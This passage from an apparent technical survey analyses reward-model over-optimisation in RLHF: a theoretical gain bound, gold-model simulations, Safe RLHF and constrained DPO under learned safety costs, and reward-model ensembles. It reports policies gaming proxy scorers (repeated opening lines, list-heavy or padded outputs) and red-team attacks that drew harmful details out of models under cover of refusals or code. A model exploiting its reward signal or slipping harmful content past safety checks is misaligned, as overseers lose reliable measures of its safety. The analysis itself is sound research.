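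Their theory treats alignment as choosing from a very large pool of responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each response a possible answer with probability p. The developer picks the pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or the future prompt, and the reference policy chooses its answers without any information about rewards. Any policy that learns from the comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference policy then satisfies

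true gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain twice. For the bound in K, it uses a standard inequality: the average of a quantity f under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean. Under the reference policy, rewards are normal, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

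true gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every positive t, and t = √(2K)/σ makes the right-hand side smallest, at σ√(2K).

For the bound in M, the proof ignores divergence and counts responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are possible answers to a given prompt. The policy has learned nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. At best, it picks the highest-reward response among the compared ones, or an unknown response if all the compared ones are below average. Let Z be the gain from this ideal choice. The average of e^(tZ) is at most the sum of the averages for the separate options, or (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

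true gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

and the best t now gives σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both bounds apply to every policy, so the smaller one sets the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete order. For large M and K, the gain is then about σ√(2 · min(K, ln(p√(2M)))). The square root inside the logarithm only halves ln M, so the upper bound is at most about √2 times this gain. The gain grows in the same way if labels are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model. The developer then ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, but needs more comparisons before the formula becomes accurate.

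According to the theorem, a developer should let K grow in step with ln(pM), because further divergence can't add to the gain. With 300,000 comparisons, the two bounds meet at 13.3 nats if p = 1 and at 6.4 nats if p = 0.001. Nobody knows the value of p for a real language model, so a developer can't yet use the theorem to set a specific value of K.

The theory also explains why gains level off, but not why they fall. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Under any policy, the average proxy score then equals the average true reward, so one can't fall while the other rises. Over-optimisation therefore requires a proxy that estimates the expected true reward incorrectly from its data.

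### Testing the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold model and trained proxies from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data came from 1,000 user prompts, about a third of them on coding. For each prompt, a fixed 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 300 pairs of responses. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

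The researchers tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-N and *tilting*. Best-of-N used N up to 8,192, which reaches a KL divergence of ln 8,192 − 1, or about 8 nats. Tilting reweighted the same responses to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The researchers recorded each proxy's highest gold gain at any strength of optimisation, then fitted a straight line between that peak and √ln M, using ten training-set sizes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that the line explains.

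| Proxy | Labels | R², best-of-N | R², tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 1.7B | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 4B | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |

Growth in proportion to M or √M fits far worse than √ln M, with an R² of 0.57 and 0.80 respectively for the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-N. The fits of ln M and √ln M are much closer. In the noisy runs, where about a third of the labels were reversed, ln M fits slightly better than √ln M for the 0.6B proxy (R² of 0.954 with best-of-N) and slightly worse for the 1.7B proxy (0.957). Statistical tests favour √ln M for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but they don't distinguish between the two formulas for the 0.6B proxy with either kind of label.

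This is unsurprising, because the two formulas are hard to tell apart over the tested range. Between M = 600 and M = 300,000, a graph of √ln M against ln M departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. The experiments support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but the support for the square root comes more from the theorem than from the data.

Under either formula, extra comparisons soon bring small returns. Raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases √ln M by about a quarter, from 2.83 to 3.55, and doubling M to 600,000 adds less than 3%. The fitted lines don't pass through zero, so the measured gains may not grow by exactly these percentages.

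The experiment also matches the theorem only loosely. The test prompts were new, so none of the responses the proxies chose had appeared in a comparison. Taken literally, the theorem would allow no gain in this case. But reward models learn features that carry over to new prompts, and Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this. They also found that gold scores on four sample prompts were somewhat skewed, whereas the theory assumes a normal distribution.

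Two choices in the experiment limit its practical use. The researchers enlarged M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels. They also found each peak using the gold scores, which a developer would not have.

### A 2026 simulation that trains policies

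Best-of-N and tilting only choose among responses that the reference policy has already written. Malik and colleagues found that such tests can fail to predict the results of PPO. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) instead trained policies on short stories. Its gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using readers' votes to determine the better story in each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

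The proxies are *generative* reward models, which write a verdict instead of outputting a score. They have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on other pairs of stories that the gold model had relabelled. "Answer-only" proxies name the better story immediately, while "thinking" proxies reason first. The policies have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with *online* DPO. In this method, the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories during training, and the proxy picks the better story in each pair.

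Raychev and colleagues measured progress with Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into points. In one run with a thinking proxy and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy's Elo rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460 when judged by the proxy, but fell from 803 to 501 when judged by the gold model. At these ratings, a story from the later policy would beat one from the earlier policy 72% of the time under the proxy and 15% of the time under the gold model.

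Higher proxy accuracy again did not reliably lead to a better policy. Thinking proxies agreed with the gold model more often on held-out pairs at every size, but answer-only proxies produced the better policy at its peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The uncertainty intervals for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight, but they don't account for variation between training runs. The two kinds of proxy were also trained differently, so the reasoning itself may not be responsible.

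One thinking proxy produced a better policy at 79% accuracy than after further training raised its accuracy to 82%.

Larger proxies helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only proxies, increasing the proxy from 4 to 14 billion parameters raised the average of the five best gold ratings by about 160 Elo points. Policy size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking proxy, the gold rating peaked around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and near the end of training for the two smaller policies. The results don't directly conflict, because Gao and colleagues located their peaks by KL divergence rather than training step.

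A weaker KL penalty did no visible harm in a separate set of shorter runs with an answer-only proxy. The smallest KL weight, 0.002, gave the highest gold rating, but these runs may have ended before the gold rating started to fall.

### Limits of the gold-model design

A gold model also has flaws, and a policy can learn to exploit them as well as the proxy's. Raychev and colleagues found that 94% of the stories from one highly rated policy began with the same line. They also had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compare stories from policies trained with answer-only and thinking proxies. The gold ratings imply that the answer-only policies' stories should win about 69% of the time with 4-billion-parameter proxies and 82% with 14-billion-parameter ones. In the Qwen3 model's judgments, they won 43% and 63% of the time, with 40 comparisons in each group. The gap suggests that part of the measured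 advantage reflects preferences specific to the gold model, although the second judge is not a person either.

Gao and colleagues name the same limitation. Their design includes the difference between a proxy and its labels, but not the difference between the labels and what people want. Real training has both, so the simulations could underestimate the damage from over-optimisation. Similarity between the models could also distort the results. Raychev and colleagues built their gold model, proxies and policies from one model family, and such models may share mistakes that the gold scores can't reveal. Aouad and colleagues used different families for the gold model and the proxies, and they list human preferences and policy training as the next things to test.

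These experiments all optimise a single score, with no second proxy for safety, no required margin b and no multiplier λ that responds to both proxies. Researchers could extend the design by adding a gold safety model and checking whether a policy that meets the margin on the proxy also meets it on the gold score. If a learned safety score followed the illustrative best-of-N curve above, optimising against it could never raise the gold score by more than 1.25. If a developer set b = 2, the policy might meet the margin on the proxy but could not meet it on the gold score, however much it was optimised against that proxy.

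## Training experiments with learned safety constraints

Training under a safety constraint uses two learned scores, whereas the gold-model simulations optimise only one. The published experiments with safety constraints differ mainly in how they evaluated the result. They used paid labellers, GPT-4, or learned safety models like the ones that set the constraint. By all of these measures, training made the policies safer. Labellers and GPT-4 can catch harmful responses that a safety model wrongly scores as safe, so their judgments are stronger evidence than the safety model's scores.

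### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and named the policies from their three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used new responses and newly trained scorers. The second and third rounds also used extra prompts from red-team attacks on the latest policy.

Some attacks led the model to refuse but give harmful details while explaining why. Others asked it to play a role, to list the advantages of something harmful, or to follow formatting instructions that hid the request. For example, Beaver-v1 would not judge directly whether a person's race made them a good government official, but it wrote a Python program that did so. These responses resemble the disguised harmful answers in the earlier theoretical example. Labelling them may help the next cost model score them correctly.

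The labellers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and Dai and colleagues converted the results to Elo ratings. The last column of the table gives the share of comparisons that Beaver-v3 would be expected to win against Alpaca-7B, calculated from these ratings on the usual Elo scale.

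| Quality | Judge | Elo gain over Alpaca-7B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | GPT-4 | 245 | 80% |
| Helpfulness | People | 364 | 89% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-4 | 268 | 82% |
| Harmlessness | People | 238 | 80% |

These results are the strongest evidence for constrained training because human labellers judged the trained policy's own responses. If the policy had only learned to exploit the cost model, the number of responses they labelled harmful would not have fallen so much.

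The 2.45% figure still has two weaknesses. The evaluation prompts included a tenth of the red-team prompts from each phase, but the researchers had written those to attack Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2. New attacks aimed at Beaver-v3 would probably succeed more often. The project's labellers also supplied the training labels and the final judgments. If they tended to overlook some kind of harm, the cost model would learn the same error and the evaluation would not reveal it.

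The experiment also can't show how much the new scorers contributed, because Dai and colleagues changed the prompts, the cost limit and several training settings at the same time. For example, the weight on a term that keeps the policy close to its supervised training data fell from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Each round's KL penalty also used the previous round's policy as its reference, so three rounds could take Beaver-v3 much further from Alpaca-7B than the penalty would allow in a single round. To isolate the effect of refitting, researchers would need a second three-round run that kept the first round's scorers.

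### The path of the multiplier

Dai and colleagues set λ to 1 at the start of the first and third rounds and to 0.5 at the start of the second. They report that λ shrank, as intended, when the policy met its cost limit. By the third round, the policy was safe enough by the cost model's scores that training mostly maintained its safety. A smaller λ limits over-optimisation of the cost model because training puts less weight on lowering the cost once the policy is within the limit.

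Their update rule raises λ faster than it lowers it, because each change in the logarithm of λ is proportional to λ. With the first round's step size of 0.01 and an average cost 5 above the limit, λ doubles from 1 to 2 in about 11 updates. With an average cost 5 below the limit, λ takes about 20 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5 and another 40 to reach 0.25. A temporary run of high costs can therefore affect the balance between helpfulness and safety for some time afterwards.

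The researchers compared this method with fixed cost weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, using GPT-4 to judge the results. The lowest and highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the changing λ.

In theory, a fixed weight with the right value should do equally well, because the constrained optimum is also the optimum for a fixed weight equal to the final λ. Huang and colleagues' one-shot method depends on this fact. The seven weights may have missed the best value. Another possible reason is the formula for the fixed-weight runs, which does not divide the combined score by 1 + λ. If the researchers trained with the formula as written, a high weight also weakened the KL penalty relative to the score. The comparison shows that adjusting λ automatically worked better than this coarse search, but not that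 λ must change during training.

### Constraints that keep a reward within its useful range

A safety constraint normally sets a minimum score. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) instead used constraints to stop training from raising a score too far. They studied composite rewards, which combine several reward models that each measure one aspect of language quality. Raising a component's score beyond some point makes the responses worse. They found that correlation between the components significantly affects where these points are.

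A made-up example shows one way this can happen. Let two reward models have average scores r₁ and r₂, and let the true quality of the responses be

r₁ + r₂ − (r₁² + r₂² + 2k·r₁r₂)/8.

The squared terms represent the damage from pushing each score too far. The number k measures how much the two models reward the same flaw, such as unnecessary length. If training raises only one score and leaves the other at zero, quality peaks when that score is 4, regardless of k.

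| Overlap k | Best level when both scores rise together | Quality at that level | Quality with both scores at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

If the overlap is complete, a developer who measures each limit separately and then applies both would lose the entire gain. Developers therefore need to measure the limits with all the components in use.

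Moskovitz and colleagues turn the limits into constraints, whose multipliers act as weights that change during training. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on RLHF with several reward models and automated judges, points out that each reward model may have its own flaws, so stopping training at one common point is impractical. This is a reason to treat the components separately.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses the method as a baseline and describes its objective as staying close to the initial policy while bringing each reward to its target. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative and lower a score that exceeds the target. The multiplier in an ordinary safety constraint cannot fall below zero, so it never lowers a safety score that has gone past its useful range.

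The targets are difficult to find. For the 2025 baseline, the researchers trained policies with PPO and no KL penalty, then plotted the results against a gold model to see where further increases stopped helping. They used a single language-model scorer, but describe the original experiments as using several rule-based rewards. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single training run, using a gradient-free optimisation method.

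They report that their constraints improved evaluation performance, but both ways of finding the targets need a better measure of quality than the reward being limited. A developer without a gold model would have to use human judgments, which might be affordable because the method needs only one target for each component. Applied to a safety model, the method would give the margin b a maximum as well as a minimum, because requiring a larger learned gain could reduce true safety.

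### Predicted and measured safety margins

Huang and colleagues tested whether their one-shot method could achieve a chosen safety margin. They used Alpaca-7B as the reference policy and the first-round reward and cost models from Safe RLHF as scorers, with the sign of the cost reversed. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and calculated the λ needed for each of eight margins. They then trained one policy for each λ with a KL weight of 0.1. Each run took about 15 hours on a single GPU.

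To measure the result, the researchers generated two new responses to each test prompt and scored them with the same two models. The table compares the predicted gain in average safety score with a 95% confidence interval for the measured gain.

| λ | Predicted gain | Interval for measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
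| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions are inside their intervals, including the last, which is at the very edge. The other two are slightly too low, so those policies did better than predicted. At the three largest margins, the middle of the interval is 0.1 to 0.2 below the prediction, which suggests training fell slightly short of the optimum there. Overall, the calculation predicted the results well, even though the method never updates λ during training.

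This agreement shows that the optimisation worked, and that the λ obtained from the scored responses also worked for new responses from a trained policy. It does not show that the policies are safe, because the same cost model set the constraint and measured the outcome. Any response it wrongly scores as safe raises both the predicted and the measured gain. In terms of the earlier error bound, the experiment tests the optimisation error u but not the scorer error ε_g.

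The earlier formula for normally distributed scores gives a rough idea of how much this matters. At λ = 0.10, the predicted gain is −1.42. Extrapolating to λ = 0 suggests that optimising helpfulness alone would lower the safety score by about 2, which is κ/β in that formula.

| Learned gain | True gain if reliability is 0.8 | True gain if reliability is 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| 5.39 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

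The value of 0.48 is the pessimistic estimate for the first Safe RLHF cost model. With that reliability, a policy that exactly meets a margin of 1.20 would be less safe than Alpaca-7B. These figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that the spread of scores stays the same as λ changes, and in the experiment it appears to shrink.

The predicted gain rises with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the safety score among responses to the same prompt, divided by β. The predictions imply a variance of about 0.7 between λ = 0.35 and 0.50, but only about 0.1 between 1.25 and 2.00. A strict constraint therefore leaves responses with nearly equal safety scores, so even small errors in those scores can change which responses the policy favours.

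Part of this fall may come from the limited number of samples. Reweighting 128 responses can represent a policy at most ln 128, or 4.9 nats, from the reference policy. Small samples also miss the safest responses, which makes the estimate of λ too high. If safety scores were normally distributed, the best of 10 responses would average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 128 would average 2.6. The number of prompts mattered less, and λ was stable with about 600 prompts when the margins were reasonably large. An overestimated λ makes the policy safer than required, as measured by the learned score, but somewhat less helpful.

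### GPT-4's judgments

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each trained policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's. They tested safety with Dai and colleagues' prompts, and helpfulness with general requests from AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Again, a larger λ generally made the policies safer and less helpful. For any given level of helpfulness, the one-shot method had a higher safety win rate than the other methods they tested, including Safe RLHF's Beaver-v1 and policies trained with ordinary DPO.

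The win rate judged by GPT-4 is better evidence than the cost model's scores, because GPT-4 may not prefer a response that exploits a quirk of the cost model. But the win rate measures only improvement over Alpaca-7B, and labellers in the Safe RLHF project had found more than half of that model's responses harmful. A policy could beat Alpaca-7B often and still give many harmful answers.

Win rates also don't show directly whether the policy achieved its margin, but they could provide a check. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if every response's true safety score rose by 1.20, a judge would prefer the new response 77% of the time. A rise of 5.39 would increase this to more than 99%. If GPT-4's win rates levelled off well below the rates implied by the gains in the safety model's scores, that would suggest over-optimisation of the safety model, although disagreement between GPT-4 and the original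 labellers could also cause the gap.

The GPT-4 safety win rates are also harder to interpret because they include some credit for helpfulness. In both projects, the safety instructions list the harm categories from the Safe RLHF labelling scheme, but they also call for higher scores for responses that follow the user's instructions. Once a response meets the safety criteria, it has to offer more helpful information to score higher. A bare refusal can therefore lose to a fuller answer that is equally safe.

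The sample responses show failures that average scores would not show. When asked how to write a phishing email, the policy trained at λ = 2 warned that this was illegal, then described how such emails imitate a company's format, link to a fake website and create urgency. This looks similar to the partial refusals that Dai and colleagues found when they attacked their own models. Another policy, trained with DPO only for safety and a KL weight of 0.01, refused in garbled English. One example of each failure is too few to estimate how common they are, but garbled text is a familiar result of optimising a score with a weak KL penalty.

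### Comparisons between safety signals

None of these experiments varied only the accuracy of the safety model. Two comparisons came close by replacing the cost model with another source of safety scores.

In the first experiment, Dai and colleagues used the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost. GPT-4 judged that the resulting policy improved much less in harmlessness than the policy trained with the full cost model. According to Dai and colleagues, the rankings behind the full cost model give training a direction for improvement, while the safe and unsafe labels help to balance safety against helpfulness. The result supports the earlier point that sign accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a cost model is in training.

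The second comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who built a version of their method that needs no separate scorers. They trained one policy with DPO on the helpfulness comparisons and another on the safety comparisons, then used DPO's reward formula to turn each policy's log-probabilities into scores. The remaining steps were the same as before.

GPT-4 judged these policies slightly worse than the ones trained with separate scorers. To find out why, Huang and colleagues drew *reliability diagrams*, which plot predicted probabilities against observed frequencies. They computed the predicted probabilities by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the two scores in each test pair. Scores from the reward and cost models were better calibrated overall than those from the DPO policies, and the researchers think this partly explains the difference in policy quality.

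Poor calibration can affect the policy by changing the size of the scores. In the earlier example, a safety model that doubled every difference made the policy's gain look twice as large as it was. Doubling the helpfulness differences too would keep the balance between the two scores the same for a given λ, but would halve the relative strength of the KL penalty. An accuracy test would not detect either problem.

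The comparison doesn't prove that calibration caused the difference, because the two kinds of scorer may also differ in accuracy. The Safe RLHF cost model learned from safe and unsafe labels as well as comparisons, while the DPO policies learned only from comparisons. Also, only GPT-4 judged the preference-based policies. Huang and colleagues left them out of the test of measured margins because the preference-based version uses no safety model.

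A more direct experiment would reverse a growing share of the harmlessness labels, fit a cost model to each version of the data, and train a policy with each cost model under the same constraint. People or an independent model would then judge the policies. Malik and colleagues did something similar for helpfulness. Some of their PPO runs used reward models trained on reversed preferences, and these runs produced clearly worse policies. With a safety constraint, the damage could be harder to notice, because λ would adjust until the policy met its limit as measured by the cost model, even if that model was poor.

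### Constrained DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) also replaces PPO with DPO but keeps adjusting λ. For each value of λ, the method combines the learned reward and cost into a single score, r − λc, and uses it to relabel the preferences in an existing dataset. It then trains a policy on the new preferences, estimates the policy's average cost, and adjusts λ accordingly. After a set number of rounds, it returns the policy with the highest average reward among those that meet the cost limit.

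The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 15,000 entries from BeaverTails with the cost limit set at 0. The evaluation used five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, judged only by learned reward and cost models. The last column below gives an estimate of how many responses have a cost above zero, assuming that the published spread is a standard deviation and that costs are normally distributed.

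| Policy | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of costs | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

Ordinary DPO made the model more helpful and slightly more harmful by these scores, as expected when training ignores safety. Both constrained DPO policies met the cost limit. Liu, Zheng and Sun consider the one with λ = 0.4 the best because it has the higher reward.

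The estimates in the last column suggest that almost half of that policy's responses have a positive cost, which means the cost model scores them as more likely unsafe than safe. The share could be different, since the true distribution of costs may not be normal. But the average is so close to zero, and the spread so wide, that meeting the limit is weak evidence about the cost of any individual response. The researchers acknowledge the wide spread and note that their objective concerns the expected cost more than its variance.

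The comparison with Safe RLHF is also uneven. Beaver-v1 comes from the older LLaMA model, while the constrained DPO policies come from Llama 2. Dai and colleagues trained Beaver-v1 with the same cost limit of 0, but its average cost in this test was −11.64, so it gave up reward for more safety than the limit required. The constrained DPO policy with λ = 1 is a fairer comparison, and it has a higher reward than Beaver-v1 and a slightly higher cost.

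Choosing the final policy by its learned scores also makes the algorithm more likely to return a policy whose safety the cost model overestimates. Among policies whose true costs are near the limit, the algorithm can accept only those whose estimated costs are low enough. A final test with new responses would remove the bias caused by chance in sampling, but not the bias caused by errors in the cost model.

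### Averages that hide unsafe responses

The constrained DPO result shows in practice how a limit on average cost lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, either within one prompt or across prompts. A policy can meet the limit by giving answers with very low costs to easy questions, even if it gives harmful answers to dangerous ones.

Costs of large magnitude make this worse. The Safe RLHF cost is a log-odds, so a cost of −8 already corresponds to a risk of only 0.03%. Lowering the cost from −8 to −20 reduces the risk by at most that amount, but in the average it offsets a 12-unit increase in another response's cost. Two responses with costs of −20 and +13 average −3.5, which meets the −3 limit from the later Safe RLHF rounds, even though the second response is almost certainly unsafe.

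One remedy is to convert each cost to a probability before averaging. The two responses then have an average risk of about 50%, which would exceed any reasonable limit. A response's risk can't fall below zero, however negative its cost, so a very safe response can't fully offset an unsafe one. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, and many guard models are overconfident.

*Rectified policy optimisation* instead counts only violations. In its simplest form, it replaces the cost c with max(c, 0), so a cost of −20 counts as zero and cannot offset a positive cost. Both the constrained DPO policy with λ = 0.4 and Beaver-v1 have an ordinary average cost within the limit. Assuming again that costs are normally distributed, the average of max(c, 0) is about 6.4 for the DPO policy and 0.6 for Beaver-v1.

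Counting only violations makes the method more sensitive to false alarms. Suppose the cost model wrongly gives one safe response in ten a cost of +2. A policy whose responses are all safe then has an average violation of 0.2. If the limit is zero, λ keeps rising until the policy stops giving those responses, even if they are the most useful ones. The method also does nothing about harms the cost model misses, because a harmful response that the model gives a negative cost does not count as a violation.

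## Experiments with ensembles and uncertainty penalties

When a cost model wrongly scores a harmful answer as safe, developers can't detect the mistake from its output alone. A second cost model might score the answer differently, which would show that at least one of them is wrong. For this reason, developers can use an *ensemble*, training several scorers separately and combining their outputs. Experiments since 2023 have found that ensembles of reward models delay or reduce over-optimisation, but the results differ on whether ensembles can eliminate it. Nearly all of this work concerns helpfulness or general quality rather than safety constraints.

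### Three rules for combining scores

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues at Cambridge and University College London compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble's reward models. The first takes the mean of the scores. The second, worst-case optimisation, takes the minimum. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimisation, takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

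| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 6 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.9 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The fifth model probably scores response A too high. Its score makes A win when the scores are averaged, but the two cautious rules select B.

For cost models, where a high score means danger, the cautious choice is the maximum, or the mean plus a multiple of the variance. If five cost models score a response −4, −4, −3, −3 and +2, the response counts as safe under the mean of −2.4 but unsafe under the maximum of +2.

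In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that the minimum only makes sense if all members use the same zero point. The mean doesn't need a shared zero point. Bradley-Terry training doesn't set one, so if one member's scores on a prompt all happen to be 10 points lower, that member always supplies the minimum and the other four have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra loss term that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. The Safe RLHF cost model already has a zero point from its safe and unsafe labels.

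### Ensembles in a gold-model simulation

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and proxies of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds. The seed determined the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer, which outputs the score. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

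The best-of-N experiments used the 44-million-parameter proxies, with N up to 12,500 (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats). With exact labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single proxies. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75% (the paper's abstract gives "up to 70%"). The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but the mean over-optimised when labels were noisy.

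These percentages compare results at the largest N, where single proxies had already passed their peak. A developer who stopped at the peak would gain less from switching to an ensemble. The percentages also depend on the gold scale's zero point.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a KL weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, which made the final policy significantly worse. The ensemble therefore let the policy move further from its starting point before the gold score fell.

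The researchers also tracked disagreement between ensemble members during PPO with noisy labels. When the policy optimised the mean, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times, which suggests it was moving towards responses that only some members overrated. With a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but a fifth member added little. Ensembles also helped when the proxies were larger or had more data, so they add to those improvements.

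### Ensembles with different pre-training

All the reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pre-trained model. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, asked whether that makes the models' mistakes too similar. They pre-trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameter values and the sample of pre-training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue, used real human preferences.

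The 25 models had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when the researchers used them to select responses. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.2, while scores from models with the same pre-training rose by 2.0 and scores from models with different pre-training rose by 1.7. So models that share pre-training also share some of their overestimates.

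The next table shows how often the selected response beat one from the initial policy, as judged by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. All the reward models in the table have 3 billion parameters.

| Reward models | Rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | none | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pre-training | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
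| Five with the same pre-training | Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
| Five with different pre-training | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five with different pre-training | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Combining reward models with different pre-training roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble on summaries. The plain mean of the models' scores worked best here, unlike in Coste and colleagues' noisy simulation, except that cautious rules did slightly better with the smaller reward models on summaries.

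For reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight. If reducing the KL weight lowers the larger reward model's score, the policy has over-optimised. The ensembles below use the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward models for summaries | Score at β = 0.03 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Single, 770 million parameters | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Five with the same pre-training | 1.66 | 1.56 |
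| Five with different pre-training | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| Single, 220 million parameters | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five with the same pre-training | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five with different pre-training | −0.34 | −0.82 |

With 770-million-parameter reward models, only the ensemble whose members had different pre-training avoided a decline, and with 220 million parameters every policy got worse. The 3-billion-parameter reward models showed no decline at these KL weights, but the judge had been trained on the same preferences and may have shared their errors. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, as the judge, they found more over-optimisation.

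### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns in the outputs that an ensemble had failed to prevent. About half of the answers from the policy trained for helpful dialogue contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became short and left out numbers. Policies trained with the ensemble developed these patterns just as policies trained with its individual members did.

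Averaging can't remove a habit like this. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.5 and an individual part with variance 0.5. Averaging M members leaves the shared part alone and divides the individual part by M, so

error variance of the mean = 0.5 + 0.5/M.

| Members | Error variance, half shared | Error variance, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
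| 5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0 |

Averaging five members removes 80% of the error that averaging can remove, which fits the small gain that Coste and colleagues saw from a fifth member. Disagreement between members understates the remaining error because it reflects only the part of each member's error that the others don't share. A developer relying on it would estimate the mean's error variance at 0.1 when it is really 0.6.

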